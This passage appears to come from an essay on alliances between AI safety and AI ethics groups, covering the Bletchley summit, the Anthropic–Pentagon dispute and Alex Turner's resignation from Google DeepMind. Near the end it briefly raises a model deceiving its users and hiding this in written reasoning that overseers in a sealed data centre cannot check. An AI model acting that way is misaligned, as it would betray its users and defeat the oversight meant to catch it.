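The British government's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park shows how an attempt at cooperation can create resentment when the organisers choose the guests and the subject themselves. Days before it opened, more than a hundred organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, criticised it in an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. They objected that the meeting was behind closed doors, that large technology companies and speculative risks dominated it, and that it marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The summit included a round table on democracy and civil rights, but this didn't resolve the complaint, because the signatories wanted to help set the agenda, not just see their subject on it.

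The same summit led to a more successful joint project, the International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned review of the scientific evidence chaired by Bengio. Its senior advisers have included Hinton and Russell, who fear that people will lose control of AI, and Narayanan, who thinks such fears are exaggerated. The first full edition, published in January 2025, discussed bias and loss of control in the same chapter, as ways that AI systems can malfunction. It recommended no policies, so it could describe disagreements without resolving them. That makes wide participation easier, but an ethics researcher whose main complaint is that companies have too much power may get little from a report that doesn't propose reducing it.

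The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI aims to join the two fields, as its name suggests. Its founders set it up in 2024 as a "unified voice", with Russell as chair of its steering committee. Roytburg and Miller describe it as explicitly placed between safety, ethics and alignment, and addressed their call for joint research to its members. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite its creation as a sign that people are already working to connect the two communities. In February 2026 the association had an opportunity to speak out on a present harm that both communities care about.

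### The dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon had begun pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic already had a $200 million contract, but refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave the company until Friday 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would cancel the contract and label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would stop military contractors from using its models.

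Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, was at the association's conference in Paris when he read about the ultimatum. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he recalls that nobody else there mentioned it. He asked Russell, who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, to have the association support Anthropic. From the stage, Russell called the Pentagon's behaviour an "extortion racket" and said he would try to poll the members. The interim director, Mark Nitzberg, asked for a show of hands, and almost everyone supported a statement. According to Turner, Nitzberg told him that Russell would sign for the association if two-thirds of members agreed, and otherwise in his own name.

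The poll never took place and no statement appeared. Turner says Nitzberg's reasons kept changing: the association needed more time, didn't know which principle to cite, saw drawbacks in joining a news story, and finally no longer needed to speak because Anthropic had done so. This is Turner's side of private conversations, which he warns readers can't check. His belief that fear of the Trump administration was part of the reason is a guess, but the public promise and the missing statement don't depend on his interpretation.

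A young organisation with members in many countries may have good reasons to be careful about taking a position within two days. That doesn't explain why the association made no statement in the following two months, while Google was still negotiating with the Pentagon. Its members had apparently agreed on the issue, but it had no procedure for turning their agreement into a statement and no leader willing to make one without that procedure.

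The nonprofit Protect Democracy organised a legal brief in which AI professionals, including employees of Anthropic's competitors, told a court that Anthropic's concerns were legitimate. Turner persuaded Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to sign it. He also collected about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition to Dean and spent his holidays writing a 25-page alternative contract. It would require human control over each use of force and bar the military from using AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who weren't already under investigation. A review body would oversee the contracts, and a yearly report to all of Google's AI staff would list any decisions the company had overruled.

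Google signed a deal in April without adopting any of this. The contract stated that nobody should use the system for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no right to veto lawful military decisions. Turner left on 9 June. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026), he concludes that "society cannot rely on ethics-motivated people standing firm" and that it needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws. Much of this resembles the views of Loi and colleagues at AlgorithmWatch. The OECD lists his resignation in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards (OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal*, 2026).

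His campaign may have had some effect. Turner quotes a New York Times report that the legal brief made some Pentagon officials more reluctant to rely on Google, because it reminded them that the company had dropped a military contract in 2018 after employees protested. Dean left Google in August to start a company, though he didn't publicly connect his departure with the deal.

Turner's case also weakens the idea that safety researchers must choose between present and future harms. He began by objecting to Google's business with the Department of Homeland Security after the department's officers killed at least two people in January. His research gave him another reason to object. In a sealed military data centre, Google's overseers couldn't check a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, and by default nobody else would be trained to. Secrecy would therefore make it harder to detect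 both civil liberties abuses and an AI working against its users.

The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. A federal judge in California called the move "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". But in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in October. The company has suffered more for its position than anyone does for signing a declaration.

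The refusal has not won over Anthropic's best-known critics in AI ethics. In November, Gebru was still saying that Anthropic and OpenAI used talk of catastrophe to attract investors and defence contracts. She has a point about the contracts, since Anthropic objected to two uses of its models, not to military work in general. Turner, who admires the company's stand, notes that even its chief executive doesn't know what part, if any, its model Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. Anyone who opposes supplying armies with AI will see Anthropic as a supplier with some scruples. Still, Anthropic refused to help with mass surveillance when refusing was expensive, which is evidence against the critics' claim that safety advocates care only about imaginary harms.

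Turner's complaint about senior researchers resembles the one Mitchell made about Hinton. Turner says that Hinton, Bengio and Russell were all publicly silent when Anthropic was under threat, although Hinton had criticised Google's change of policy on military AI in 2025. Turner asked Bengio, whose office declined without giving a reason, but never reached Hinton directly. As in 2020, people who had warned about AI for years said little when a company or government punished somebody for raising a concern.

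### Narrow aims and broad ones

Overall, the narrow alliances have the better record. The campaign against pre-emption asked for a single vote, and the labour letter asked for attention to workers in one area of law, so people could support either without agreeing about superintelligence. The superintelligence statement and the Pro-Human Declaration attracted a wider range of people, but it is hard to say whether those alliances held together, because their signatories didn't have to do anything afterwards and so had little reason to split.

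An alliance needs more than a narrow aim. It also needs members who will accept the consequences of what they have agreed to, and a way to make decisions when they disagree. The association's proposed statement in support of Anthropic was very narrow, and nearly everyone in the room wanted it, but it would have meant publicly opposing a government that was then punishing a company for disagreeing. The unions and consumer groups that wrote to Congress took no comparable risk.

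Narrow alliances have also mostly tried to prevent something, which is easier than passing a law. None of the alliances described here has yet passed a new federal law. Turner, both sets of forecasters and many ethics researchers support audits, whistleblower protection and disclosure, so these would be good subjects for one. The Future of Life Institute has endorsed the unions' demands on discrimination and workers' rights. It would learn more about the strength of that alliance by asking the unions to support a bill on testing the most powerful models.
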